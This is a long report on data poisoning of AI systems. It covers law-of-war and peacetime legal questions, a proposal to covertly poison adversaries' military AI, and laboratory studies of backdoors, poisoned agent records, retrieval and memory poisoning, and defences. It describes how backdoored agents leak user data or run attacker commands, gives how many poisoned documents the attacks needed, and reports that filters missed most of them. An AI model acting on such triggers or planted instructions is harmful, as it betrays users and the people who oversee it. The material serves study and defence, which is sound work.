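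Deceiving a computer in this way is not new either. In the 1960s and 1970s the US Air Force planted sensors in the jungles of Laos and used computers to process their data so that it could attack the North Vietnamese supply system. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) judges the expensive project mildly successful at best and says the enemy on the ground easily spoofed it. Hershkovitz also concedes that poisoning has civilian precedents in ideological editing campaigns on Wikipedia and in link farms built to manipulate search rankings.

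Training-time poisoning is closer to sabotage than to intrusion. Gary Corn and Eric Jensen, two American law professors, classify it as sabotage in the *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume* (2024), published by the Lieber Institute's online journal, Articles of War. Their precedents include the 1916 Black Tom bombing, in which Germany destroyed war supplies in New York harbour, and the "Farewell Dossier" operation of the early 1980s, in which the United States supplied the Soviet Union with doctored software that, by their account, led to a major pipeline disaster. The Farewell operation resembles poisoning more than a break-in because the Soviets brought in the software themselves.

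White argues that sabotage usually damages a recognisable object soon after the act, and that contaminating an armoured vehicle's petrol, for example, does little harm to civilians. Poisoned data may have no effect for years and then spread through every system that shares the dataset, often without human involvement. White sees no solid historical precedent for this. Kwik adds that the victim also differs. He imagines insurgents secretly adding a rule to a squad's training that soldiers should always rush to the middle of a room with a red carpet. Real soldiers would ask their instructor why, but a model learns the rule, as does every other system built on that model, which could let an attacker briefly control a whole fleet with one trigger.

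Bots that post false port reports are practising a familiar kind of deception on a new kind of reader, the AI agent. They differ from older deception mostly in scale and price, and checking a report against a truly independent source is still a remedy. A backdoor learned from poisoned data is less like traditional deception because it changes the model itself, whereas a decoy does not alter the people it fools. This difference affects who should handle each threat. Cyber defence teams watch networks, while intelligence analysts have experience judging whether a source is lying. A military that treats all poisoning as a cyber security problem therefore assigns the bots to the team with less relevant training.

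### Conti's proposal to poison adversaries' AI

Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) that the United States should poison the data from which its adversaries' military AI learns, naming China and Russia. Most writers on the subject want to prevent such poisoning. Conti would do it in peacetime, so that an enemy drone might misidentify American vehicles in a later war. He expects this to cost the attacker little and the defender a lot. In his view, an adversary that kept using a damaged system would fight less well, and one that lost faith in its AI might go back to slower human methods.

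Conti argues that poisoning qualifies as covert action under Title 50 of the US Code because it secretly weakens a foreign military capability. Covert action is activity to influence conditions abroad while the government conceals its role, and it requires a formal decision by the president, called a finding, and notice to Congress. He adds that a Pentagon manual, DoDM 5240.01, lets defence intelligence units operate in cyberspace below the threshold of armed conflict. The manual does not define particular techniques, and he reads it as leaving room for poisoning. Another intelligence agency would lead and the Pentagon would provide technical help, and he cites the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound as a precedent for this arrangement. He also cites a special-operations doctrine called preparation of the environment, under which forces quietly arrange favourable conditions before a fight.

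This argument depends mostly on the presidential finding. Conti says the manual permits activities that access or exploit foreign military technology, but permission to exploit a system does not obviously include permission to sabotage it. Title 50 also determines only whether an American president may order the operation, not whether the operation breaks international law.

Conti accepts that the law of armed conflict does not bind a poisoning operation in peacetime, but he would still use its principles as a guide. Planners would poison only military systems and design triggers that work only in clearly defined military situations. He writes that corrupted data may make misidentification statistically more likely, but that nobody should promise it will "ensure" misidentification. China and Russia are developing defences, including checks on where their datasets come from.

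He thinks a compromised engineer inside the adversary's programme is the method most likely to succeed, and also the riskiest. He also mentions foreign laboratories, military contractors and data repositories. His proposal is therefore much closer to espionage than to using bots on the open web. It would probably also be more precise than using bots, because an insider can see what the system learns.

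Conti partly concedes three objections. One is that the poison could spread to civilian systems. White warns of this risk for data poisoning in general, because civilian and military users share and reuse datasets. Conti's careful triggers only partly address it, since a trigger can limit when a backdoor acts but not who copies the data. Copies could even end up in American systems. Conti himself calls the United States particularly vulnerable because it relies on open-source, commercial and foreign-derived datasets.

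Escalation is a harder objection for Conti to answer, because he counts miscalculation and misfires by the adversary among the benefits of poisoning, and these can also cause escalation. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that errors in decision-support systems can lead to misidentified targets, more civilian harm and unintended escalation, even with a human formally in control. An adversary whose AI mistakes an exercise for an attack, for example, has miscalculated in a way that helps nobody. Conti does foresee that if an adversary's corrupted system killed civilians, the adversary might blame the United States, and he recommends careful targeting, ethical oversight and public messaging prepared in advance.

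The third objection is loss of control. Once the data is in someone else's model, the poisoner cannot remove it or easily find out whether it still works. The backdoor would remain even if the poisoner's government made peace with the target. Conti expects retaliation in kind and a possible loss of trust in AI worldwide, and concludes that protecting American troops justifies accepting both. This is a judgement about values as much as about risk, and he does not estimate how much protection the troops would get.

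In *The Data Is the Target*, Bresnick and Probasco argue that AI analysis of large amounts of data makes data corruption possible as a military strategy, which could profoundly affect civilian uses of data. In the port example, shipping lines, insurers and aid agencies read the same local news as the navy's agent, so a false report of a closure meant to delay ammunition can also delay grain. Hershkovitz notes that both human analysts and AI systems now draw on Wikipedia, scientific collections and open datasets. An aid agency that uses these sources has no intelligence staff to notice when they have been corrupted.

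### The law before a war begins

White's main legal point is that the law of armed conflict would not cover most data poisoning. States would poison data mostly in peacetime, and the law applies only once there is an armed conflict. Harm that appears in a later war does not bring the earlier act under that law.

Other rules apply in peacetime, but they don't fit poisoning well. Corn and Jensen consider, but don't advocate, poisoning the data behind China's AI research. They think it is unlikely to count as a use of force. It could be a prohibited intervention if the poisoner meant to coerce, for example to dictate China's actions. Carefully limited sabotage might violate neither the prohibition on force nor the one on intervention.

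*The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) examines whether poisoning violates the victim's sovereignty and finds states in three camps. France and the African Union hold that any unauthorised access to a country's systems is a violation. Most Western states require physical damage, loss of functionality or interference with government functions. Britain does not accept that sovereignty is yet a separate rule of international law in cyberspace, and the United States has avoided committing itself. A hidden backdoor does no physical damage, and nobody can demonstrate the loss of function until the trigger appears. A victim that cannot show the act was unlawful has no clear right to take countermeasures (responses that would otherwise be illegal), but it can still impose sanctions or expel diplomats.

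Kurosaki points out that the legal positions that let Britain and the United States operate in other countries' networks also leave their own AI exposed. An operation like Conti's would benefit from the same gap as an adversary's. Kurosaki thinks the French and African rule suits poisoning best, because it makes the unauthorised access itself the violation. That rule would cover a hacker who alters a training set, but not bots that post on public sites, because they gain no unauthorised access.

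White would fill the gap with the Martens Clause, a provision of the laws of war that applies basic humanitarian principles in cases the treaties do not cover. He admits that the clause yields no precise rules and that, on the orthodox view, it applies only in armed conflict.

### When corrupting data counts as an attack

During a war, a military operation that counts as an attack carries stricter legal duties than one that doesn't. Whoever carries out an attack must weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage and take precautions to reduce that harm. In other operations, the duties are chiefly to aim only at military objectives and to take constant care to spare civilians.

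The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary. Lawyers have had to work out what counts as violence in a cyber operation. Articles of War's *Gaps and Seams in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2025), by the US Army lawyer Emily Bobenrieth, sets out two influential answers. The Tallinn Manual, a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, defines an attack by whether injury, death, damage or destruction is reasonably expected. The majority view in the manual also includes a loss of function if the repair requires new physical parts. The Pentagon's own manual considers whether the effects would count as a use of force if caused by physical means.

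Governments also disagree about whether a cyber operation must cause physical harm to count as an attack. *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations* (Biggio and Kastelic, 2026), written for the UN's disarmament research institute, counts national positions. Of the 24 states that mention the notion of attack, six lean towards requiring physical harm, twelve accept wider effects, such as loss of functionality, and six do not elaborate or want further study. Most states have published no view.

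Under the narrow reading, bots that send a supply ship to the wrong port have not attacked anything, because the ship arrives late but undamaged. Under the wider reading, one of the positions that Biggio and Kastelic describe, an attack occurs when systems "no longer provide the service for which they were implemented", even temporarily. A misled agent still produces fluent recommendations on time, but they are wrong, so a lawyer could argue either way about whether it still provides the service.

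Kwik proposes to decide such cases by what the poisoner intends or can foresee. Someone who poisons a targeting system so that it fires on civilians has carried out an unlawful attack using the enemy's weapon. Merely making a system more prone to fire, when its owner may or may not use it next month, probably doesn't qualify, because too much depends on later decisions. Most poisoning falls short of an attack on this test because so much time separates the act from the harm. Backdoors are the most likely exception, because the attacker chooses when to trigger them.

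Decision-support agents make it harder to say who carried out an attack, because a human operator decides whether to follow the corrupted advice. In Articles of War's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024), Kwik suggests that lawyers would have to consider whether the operator acted reasonably in following the advice, and whether the adversary could foresee that the operator would follow it. If a staff is known to approve nearly everything its agent recommends, the poisoner can foresee the result more easily, which strengthens the case for treating the poisoner as the attacker.

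Kwik argues that a military that fields a badly poisoned system could itself be responsible for an indiscriminate attack, but only if it could have foreseen and identified the manipulation. Bobenrieth reports that an expert panel thought commanders must watch for signs of unintended behavior in AI systems, including behavior caused by poisoned data. The panel thought AI made existing legal duties more complex, which is a difference of degree from other cyber operations.

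There is also disagreement about whether data is an "object", which matters because the law protects civilian objects from attack. Biggio and Kastelic found that only 11 states had stated a view. Seven say data is an object, two say it is not and two are undecided. One state, whose position appears in the Cyber Policy Portal, a UN database, holds that "only tangible things can constitute objects", but adds that other rules still limit operations against data. According to CCDCOE's *Military objectives*, Austria takes the opposite view and considers it illegal to manipulate data so that something civilians need to survive, such as a drinking-water plant, becomes useless. Most of the Tallinn experts did not treat data as an object, and Schmitt (2015) responded to two scholars who criticised them for this.

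The dispute over whether data is an object matters a great deal for an intruder who alters hospital records, but much less for bots. A bot that publishes its own false news page has not deleted or changed anybody's data. Even if every state agreed that data is an object, there would be no damaged object unless the bots had edited a shared resource or the law came to treat the victim's polluted collection as damaged.

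### Lawful ruse or forbidden perfidy

The law of armed conflict allows ruses, which include decoys, false information and misleading signals. A false report that a port has closed is an ordinary ruse if it delays enemy ammunition and the deceiver follows the law's other rules. Most deceptions that bots could use against a military AI agent in wartime are also ordinary ruses.

Perfidy is deception that abuses the law's protections. Additional Protocol I forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by convincing them that the law requires them to spare you, for example with a fake surrender or a misused red cross, and then betraying that trust. Suppose bots flood local maps and news sites with reports that an arms depot is a clinic, the targeting agent removes it from the target list, and fighters then fire rockets from it. That is close to a textbook case of perfidy. If the fighters only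 hid there, Kwik would call it "simple perfidy", which is still an abuse but does not result in death, injury or capture.

Lawyers have mostly argued about whether anyone can commit perfidy against a machine. In his 2024 article, Kwik preferred to say no, because the rule concerns leading an adversary to believe something, and a machine only runs its program. *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (Articles of War, 2026), which he wrote with White and Dora Velenczei, argues instead that a system relies on a signal, in the sense that matters for perfidy, if the signal makes it hold fire as the law requires. The question is less pressing for decision-support agents than for autonomous weapons, because an officer reads the agent's recommendation. If the officer is deceived into not striking, even Kwik's earlier view leaves room to call that perfidy.

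Perfidy is harder to identify when the false signal means nothing to people. White, Kwik and Velenczei describe a broadcast that sounds like random noise to a human but that an enemy's AI has learned to associate with medical convoys. Although no one has displayed a red cross, they would still call it perfidy if the sender designed the noise to win protection and then used that protection to attack. They concede that the boundary between perfidy and ordinary electronic warfare is unsettled, but favor a broad reading for a practical reason. The more reliably an agent spares clinics, the more an enemy gains from a false record of one. If the law allowed this deception, armies would have a motive to build agents that give less weight to signs of protection, which would put real clinics at risk.

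## Laboratory tests of poisoned training data

Conti's proposal to poison an adversary's military AI assumes that an attacker can plant a backdoor and that it will still work when the model enters service. Researchers have tested these assumptions by poisoning training data themselves. Their attacks often succeed, but usually because the goal was simple or they had extensive access to the data.

### How a model learns a backdoor

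A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in billions of passages. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the tokens that came next more likely. To plant a backdoor, an attacker adds passages to the training data in which a trigger comes just before the behaviour the attacker wants. The same adjustments then make that behaviour more likely after the trigger.

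Ordinary performance survives because clean passages almost never contain the trigger. The model can change what it does after the trigger without making its other predictions worse. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, write the result for an agent as a rule with two cases:

$$\pi_{\theta'}(o) = \begin{cases} \pi^{\dagger}(o) & \text{if the trigger } t \text{ is in } o \\ \pi^{*}(o) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

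Here *o* is what the agent observes, π\* is its normal behaviour and π† is the behaviour the attacker wants. A logistics agent with a backdoor might assess ports correctly except when a report mentions a particular ship, in which case it always advises against the port. Researchers report both the attack success rate and the agent's performance without the trigger, because an attack that worsens ordinary performance is much easier to notice.

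### The 250-document study

Until recently, researchers measured the attacker's effort as a percentage of the training data. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) let the attacker control 0.1%, which was enough to make models produce gibberish when a trigger appeared and behave normally otherwise. But 0.1% of a large model's training data is a lot of text.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attacker must poison a fixed percentage of a model's training data. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Half of the models received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio. The rest, all at the two smallest sizes, received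 half or double that amount. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set.

Each poisoned document began with an extract of normal text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. The attack was again meant to make the model produce gibberish. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, and counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a success.

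With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016%, or roughly one token in 620,000, for the largest. The attack worked on the largest model even though it was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the 600-million-parameter model.

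The count also mattered more than the percentage in other tests. The researchers took a partly trained 6.9-billion-parameter model called Pythia and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model, to obey harmful requests only when a trigger was present. For Llama they fitted a formula to the results, where *n* is the size of the fine-tuning dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples:

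$$\text{attack success rate} \approx 0.86 \times n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

With 30 poisoned examples, this gives about 80% success in a dataset of 1,000 and 76% in a dataset of 100,000. A hundred times more data barely helps the defender. (The authors warn that other formulas would fit about as well, so it should not be stretched beyond the sizes they tested.)

### What the study does not show

In this work, models trained on data that included 250 poisoned documents produced nonsense when given a trigger. People often cite it as proof that 250 documents can steer a model's answers, but steering would mean fluent, wrong answers on a subject the attacker chose, which the work does not show. An officer who asked about a port and got random characters would know at once that something had failed. The failure could still delay the staff, but it would not lead them to send a ship to the wrong harbour.

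The 2024 study is the better evidence for steering a model through pretraining, the initial training on huge amounts of text. According to Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, when the attacker controlled 0.1% of the data, the study's attempts to change a model's beliefs also worked, and the changes survived later training on clean data. For the 13-billion-parameter model in the newer study, 0.1% would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length used there. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more data.

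Popular summaries also tend to omit the limit on the model sizes tested. In a short announcement, co-authors Davies and Gal (2025) wrote that the attack works "regardless of model size or training data volume". This is true of the range they tested, which stops at 13 billion parameters, but the largest commercial models are far bigger.

The study's results suggest that a backdoor can be removed without full retraining, contrary to a common claim. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. In Llama, fine-tuning on about 100,000 clean examples brought the attack success rate close to zero. The study also simulated the safety training that developers normally do by showing poisoned models German questions with English answers. Pythia's attack success rate fell almost to zero, and 100 such examples were enough to bring GPT-3.5's below 30%.

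This cure may not generalize well. The corrective examples closely matched the bad behaviour, and a defender who doesn't know what the backdoor does cannot write such examples. The researchers did not put their 72 gibberish models through safety training, and Reese and colleagues report that gibberish backdoors in the 2024 study survived such training when as little as 0.001% of the data was poisoned. Still, Souly and colleagues state that they "do not demonstrate any successful end-to-end poisoning attacks".

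### From web text to an agent's actions

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) came closer to an end-to-end test. The team, which included several Anthropic researchers, trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. They then used only clean data to train the models as agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server.

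The researchers compared a trigger string that never occurs in normal text with an ordinary trigger, file paths containing a certain company's name. The table gives the share of prompts on which the finished agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries.

| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary trigger | Odd string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
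| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The backdoor therefore survived clean training and was stronger in larger models. On ordinary prompts the agents almost never issued the command, and their general test scores matched those of unpoisoned models. However, counting an attack as successful if any of 32 tries works makes it look more reliable than it is. A 92.7% success rate over 32 tries could mean a rate as low as 8% on each try. The measure is useful for assessing an attacker who can wait for many users to encounter the trigger, but not one who needs a particular recommendation on a particular day.

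Some poisoned documents showed conversations in which an assistant obeyed the trigger. Others stated the rule in ordinary prose, as a technical manual might, and these worked better even though they looked less like an attack. For the largest model and the ordinary trigger, the success rate was 92.7% with the prose and 3.2% with the conversations. The paper suggests that clean training overwrites a habit more easily than a belief.

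The attack was much weaker with fewer poisoned documents. With 2,500 documents, ten times as many as in the 250-document study, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command on only 1.4% of prompts, again with 32 tries at each. This figure is rough because it comes from a single training run using the odd string, but it suggests that making an agent act takes many more poisoned documents than making a model produce gibberish. Hu and colleagues list Souly's work among studies whose backdoors survived later training, but Souly and colleagues report in an appendix that theirs did not.

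Ordinary triggers matter a great deal against a military target because an outsider may have no way to get an odd string into a classified system. A file path, a place name or a unit's designation would appear there in normal use. These triggers also carry a higher risk of discovery, since testers may use the same words.

### Backdoors in the materials that agents are built from

Hu's attack required poisoning the pretraining data. Boisvert and colleagues studied the later stage, when a developer fine-tunes an existing model on records of an agent doing its job. They tested three ways of planting a backdoor in agents that handled customer service for a shop or navigated websites. The backdoor made the agent send private user information to the attacker's server.

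In the most direct attack tested, the attacker supplied some of the fine-tuning records. For the customer service agent, 40 poisoned records alongside about 4,000 clean ones had no effect, 80 produced a success rate of 1%, and 100 produced 97%. Removing 20 of the 100 poisoned records would therefore have stopped nearly all of the attack. Attacks on the web agent first succeeded with 225 poisoned records and reached a 99% success rate with 454. In both cases, the poisoned agents completed their normal tasks about as often as clean ones.

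The attacker could also publish a backdoored model and wait for a developer to download it. The researchers fine-tuned such models on thousands of clean records, and the attack success rate stayed above 90% for customer service and at 100% for the web agent. Poisoned records had made up a quarter or half of the original fine-tuning data, so the result may not hold for a lightly poisoned model.

The third method requires no access to the dataset or the model. Developers often have a strong "teacher" model carry out tasks and then train a cheaper model on the records. Boisvert and colleagues used prompt injection to poison these records, hiding instructions in web pages and tool results that the teacher would read. The teacher followed some of them, and the cheaper model learned from the records to do the same. Training raised the hidden text's success rate from 17% to 100% against the cheaper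 customer service model and from 41% to 92% against the web agent. This is the easiest version for bots to attempt, because an operator only needs to control pages that the teacher visits.

Larger models gave no protection: the attack succeeded 47% of the time with a 3-billion-parameter model and over 99% of the time with models of 7, 14 and 32 billion. However, this attack only required the agent to take a single, fixed action, sending private data to a server. The researchers also tried to make the web agent go to the attacker's site. This succeeded 69% of the time but left the agent finishing only 5% of its tasks, and a backdoor that interferes with the agent's work is harder to hide.

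### Changing what a model favours

Fine-tuning data can steer a model's opinions, although the attacker needs far more of it. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told one model to admire a chosen subject, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, while giving short answers to everyday questions. They deleted every answer that hinted at the subject and fine-tuned other models on the rest. The remaining answers looked harmless (one converted a temperature to Fahrenheit), but the new models still picked up the preference. GPT-4.1, trained on one of these datasets with a random tenth removed as a control, named Reagan in 80% of answers to questions about its favourite figure of that kind.

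Of these experiments, this one is the closest to a slanted recommendation, and it used a commercial model, but its datasets were usually 100% poisoned. With 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000, the attack worked as well as with 4,000 among 10,000, so success depended on the percentage rather than the count. This contradicts the 250-document result, perhaps because learning a faint preference spread over thousands of answers differs from learning a fixed response to a rare trigger. A defender can dilute this kind of poison with clean data, but dilution did almost nothing against the gibberish attack. Naming a favourite president is also very different from misjudging whether a port is open.

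### A poisoned military object detector

Most tests of training-time poisoning use civilian tasks. One exception is *AutoDetect* (2025), in which Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, attacked software that finds vehicles in pictures. They built a dataset called "MilCivVeh" from public sources, with 1,456 images containing civilian cars, military trucks and tanks. They concede that it is small, shows mostly ground-level views and represents operational data poorly.

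The attack, called BadDet, pastes a small coloured square into some training images and relabels the objects in them, in this case as military trucks. An enemy could then attach a printed square to a tank, and the detector should report a truck. Earlier researchers achieved success rates of 48.5% and 75.7% on two civilian datasets by poisoning 30% of the images.

The attack did much worse on the military images. With 20% of the images poisoned, its success rate never passed 10%. With 30%, the best result was 39.4%, and with 40% it was 52.2%. By then the detector's ordinary performance had also fallen. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its detections that are correct with the share of objects it finds, dropped from 94.2 to 71.5. An army would notice this drop if it tested the detector on correctly labelled images.

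It is unclear whether the detector learned a backdoor, because it was often just as likely to call a vehicle a truck when there was no square in the picture. The paper concludes that the wrong labels probably caused most of the damage, which makes the attack closer to general sabotage than to a hidden trigger. Stealthier attacks exist for simple image classifiers, and the paper predicts serious risks if someone adapts them to object detection.

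The team then built a tool, AutoDetect, to find the poisoned images. It uses an autoencoder, a model that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. The autoencoder learned from ordinary photographs, so it reconstructs ordinary scenes well but pasted squares badly. AutoDetect measures the reconstruction error in each small area of an image and flags the image if the largest error is unusually high. On the military images it scored 0.941, which means it rated a poisoned image as more suspicious than a clean one about 94% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and the best existing tool the team tested scored 0.902.

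These scores are for squares 25 pixels wide, the same width as the areas AutoDetect checks. On a set of ordinary photographs, its score for 10-pixel squares was 0.503. The authors suggest that such small squares may be too weak to poison a model, but their own attack reached its 39.4% success rate with a 10-pixel square. They did not remove the flagged images and retrain the detector, so they have not yet shown that AutoDetect stops an attack.

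### Would a military pipeline give the attacker this access?

| Experiment | What the attacker controlled | Nearest military case |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish backdoor | 250 documents in the pretraining text | A commercial model that learned from the open web |
| Command-running agent | 2,500 to about 500,000 documents in the pretraining text | The same, though the higher figure would take a large campaign |
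| Poisoned agent records | About 100 to 450 fine-tuning records | A dishonest contractor or insider |
| Poisoned base model | The whole model | A unit that downloads a model from an untrusted publisher |
| Poisoned web pages and tools | Pages that a data-collecting agent visits | A developer that gathers training records on the open web |
| Hidden preferences | From about 40% to all of the fine-tuning data | A supplier that provides much or all of the dataset |
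| Military object detector | 20% to 40% of the images and their labels | A public image collection or a labelling contractor |

The pretraining attacks require the least from an outsider, who only has to publish text that a developer collects. Hu and colleagues cite later work that found poisoned content can get through realistic web-crawling pipelines. But in the experiments, the researchers put the poison directly into the training data. A real attacker would probably lose many documents to filters and duplicate removal.

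Fine-tuning data is easier to guard. According to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), organisations typically collect it through crowdsourcing or from open-source communities, where bots could submit poisoned examples. But if a military fine-tunes a model on its own supply records, an attacker would need an insider, a contractor or a break-in to poison them. This is one reason bots may be more effective against the documents an agent fetches at run time.

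A dataset that mixes in outside data would be more exposed to poisoning. Liezenga and colleagues write that armed forces are starting to use open datasets and ready-made models because building their own is very slow and sometimes impossible. None of these experiments used a real military fine-tuning pipeline, so they cannot show how much outside data gets into one.

### Filtering the data

Filters work well against poisoned data that looks strange. Draganov and colleagues found that a word-frequency check and an AI reviewer each caught every example of an older backdoor that used an odd word. The same methods caught less than 6% of the examples from the researchers' own attack, which hid preferences in the data, even when they told the reviewer exactly how the attack worked and what it promoted. Having another model reword every answer did not reliably help either. Of the eleven such defences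 they tried, some weakened particular attacks, but none stopped the method consistently.

Filters also performed poorly in other tests. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 clean ones and tried several filters. Most filter settings detected none of the poisoned examples, and the best F1 score was 0.378 out of 1. Boisvert and colleagues screened their directly poisoned records with four safety models, none of which caught more than 8% of them. One model also flagged about half of the clean customer service records because they contained addresses and card numbers.

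The same screening did better against the hidden instructions in web pages. One safety model caught 69% of those records with no false alarms, but it missed more than 370, above the 225 that had produced the first successful attacks. A filter that catches most poisoned records can still fail if an attack needs only a few hundred, although it raises the number the attacker must place.

### Inspecting and repairing a trained model

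A military that buys a finished model cannot filter the data it was trained on. To address this problem, IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran the TrojAI programme from 2020 and published its final results in January 2026. Research teams received collections of clean and poisoned models and had to identify the poisoned ones, first among image classifiers and later among language models and cyber-defence software.

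Reese and colleagues report that two approaches worked best. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters. It is fast but becomes less accurate as models grow. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model's behaviour to reconstruct a trigger that would produce it. This takes much more computing power but was arguably more successful. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team.

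Detectors often learned the peculiarities of the models they were trained on and did worse on new ones. Clean models also had "natural" trojans, accidental shortcuts that behave much like planted triggers, such as associating cows with grass. A detector may flag these as attacks, which is in one sense correct because an enemy could exploit natural trojans as well as planted ones.

According to the report, traditional detection is infeasible for large language models because there are too many possible triggers. The programme did not cover agents, or models with more than about 7 billion parameters. It also found no dependable way to remove a backdoor. Its repair methods lowered attack success rates, but nobody could be certain that a repaired model was clean.

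Later tests on agents and larger models have done little to change this. Boisvert and colleagues tested a tool that monitors how a model's internal activity relates to the changes made in fine-tuning. It caught every attack, but also flagged 97% of clean customer service tasks and all clean web tasks. In terms of the port calculation, an alarm that sounds in 100% of attacks and 97% of clean cases multiplies the odds of an attack by only 1.03. Boisvert and colleagues attribute the false alarms to a mismatch between the clean data they used to set up the tool and the tasks it later monitored.

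Draganov and colleagues tried to detect poisoning by questioning their trained models. This exposed the unconditional preference for Reagan every time, but it also cast suspicion on a clean model about 30% of the time. It worked much less well when a preference appeared only in response to a trigger.

Further training on clean data removed or weakened the backdoors in Souly's tests but left those in Hu's and Boisvert's in place. Boisvert and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, rewarding their agent for completing tasks. The agent got better at the tasks but leaked data as often as before, because leaking never reduced its reward. Clean training probably works best when it includes examples that directly contradict the bad behaviour, so the defender again has to know what that behaviour is. Full retraining on trusted data would avoid this problem, but few military customers could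 do it for a large commercial model.

Since nobody can guarantee clean data, Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's actions before they take effect, for example by restricting which commands it can run. This suits an agent that runs commands but would help less with a decision-support agent, whose harmful output would be a recommendation that looks like any other.

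## Laboratory tests of poisoned retrieval and memory

A false web page can mislead an agent the first time the agent reads it, while poisoned training data has no effect until a developer collects it and trains a model on it. Researchers have tested the faster method since 2024, at first on question-answering systems and more recently on agents that search, keep notes and pass messages to one another.

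### Two conditions for a poisoned document

In retrieval-augmented generation, a search program converts the question and every document into lists of numbers, then returns the few documents whose numbers lie closest to the question's. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, derived two conditions that a false document must meet. The search has to return it, and the model has to rely on it. For a question *Q*, a false document *P* and the attacker's chosen answer *R*:

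$$P \in \mathcal{E}(Q;\, D \cup \Gamma) \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{LLM}(Q, \{P\}) = R$$

Here *D* is the honest collection, Γ is everything the attacker has added, and $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of documents the search returns. The second condition assumes that the model reads *P* alone. In practice the model often reads *P* alongside honest documents, so an attack that meets both conditions is likely, but not certain, to succeed. The conditions can also conflict. For example, a page that only repeats the question would rank very high in the search but would not mislead the model.

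Zou and colleagues added five false texts per question to a collection of about 2.7 million, and the system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the chosen questions. Their attacker could not see the collection or query the model but knew the questions, which probably matters more. Five texts written for one question can fill a short list of search results, however large the collection is. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) later used only one text per question. A bot operator can guess that somebody will ask whether a port is open, but not how an analyst will phrase the question or which sources the system will search.

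In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) showed that poisoned records can cause wrong actions as well as wrong answers. They planted false examples of past work in the stored records of three agents, which drove a car, answered questions and handled patient files. The agents retrieved the false examples in 82% of trials and produced the wrong output in 63%. Unlike a backdoor in a model's weights, the attack left the model itself unchanged. However, the attacker needed write access to the records and a trigger phrase in the user's request, and an outsider has little chance of getting a military planner to type a chosen phrase.

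### Poisoned datasets and honest researchers

*Distributed Denial of Science* comes closer to what bots could do, because its attacker has no access to the agent and does not know what anyone will ask. A Carnegie Mellon University team took genuine public data on five topics: hiring discrimination, immigration and fertility in Europe, racial disparities in Philadelphia traffic stops, the safety of self-driving cars in California, and the effect of AI tools on people's motivation. They altered a copy of the data for each topic and uploaded it to one of four data-sharing sites. For example, the hiring data ended in 2021, so they added invented studies from later years. Every poisoned dataset came with a description file that argued for the false finding, but none contained hidden commands, so this was poisoning in the narrow sense, not prompt injection.

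Each dataset had two altered versions, one made to reject the finding that the genuine data supported and the other to exaggerate it. A second researcher, working independently of the one who altered the data, wrote three research prompts per topic: a neutral sentence, a longer request with some direction on method, and a request for critical analysis. None of the prompts named a dataset. The team tested three commercial agents: Anthropic's Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.7), OpenAI's Codex (GPT-5.5) and Google's Gemini CLI (Gemini 3.1 Pro). The team ran every combination five times, for 450 runs in total.

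The agents retrieved the poisoned dataset in 84.22% of runs. In 49.56%, false statistics or conclusions reached the final write-up without any caveat, which the team counted as full success. An agent cannot pass on data it never retrieved, so the rate given retrieval is a simple division:

$$P(\text{full success} \mid \text{retrieved}) = \frac{0.4956}{0.8422} \approx 0.59$$

An agent that had the false data therefore passed it on uncritically about 59% of the time. (The study's own figure of 59.33% is something else: it adds partial successes, in which the agent raised a caveat, and covers all 450 runs.)

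The attack failed completely in 183 runs, but in 71 of those the agent never retrieved the poisoned data. Some agents searched for a single word such as "fertility" and got so many results that the poisoned dataset was lost among them, while others used so many keywords that the search missed it. In the totals, these runs look like cases where the agent resisted the attack, but many of the attacks could have succeeded if the dataset had been better placed or the search had happened to find it.

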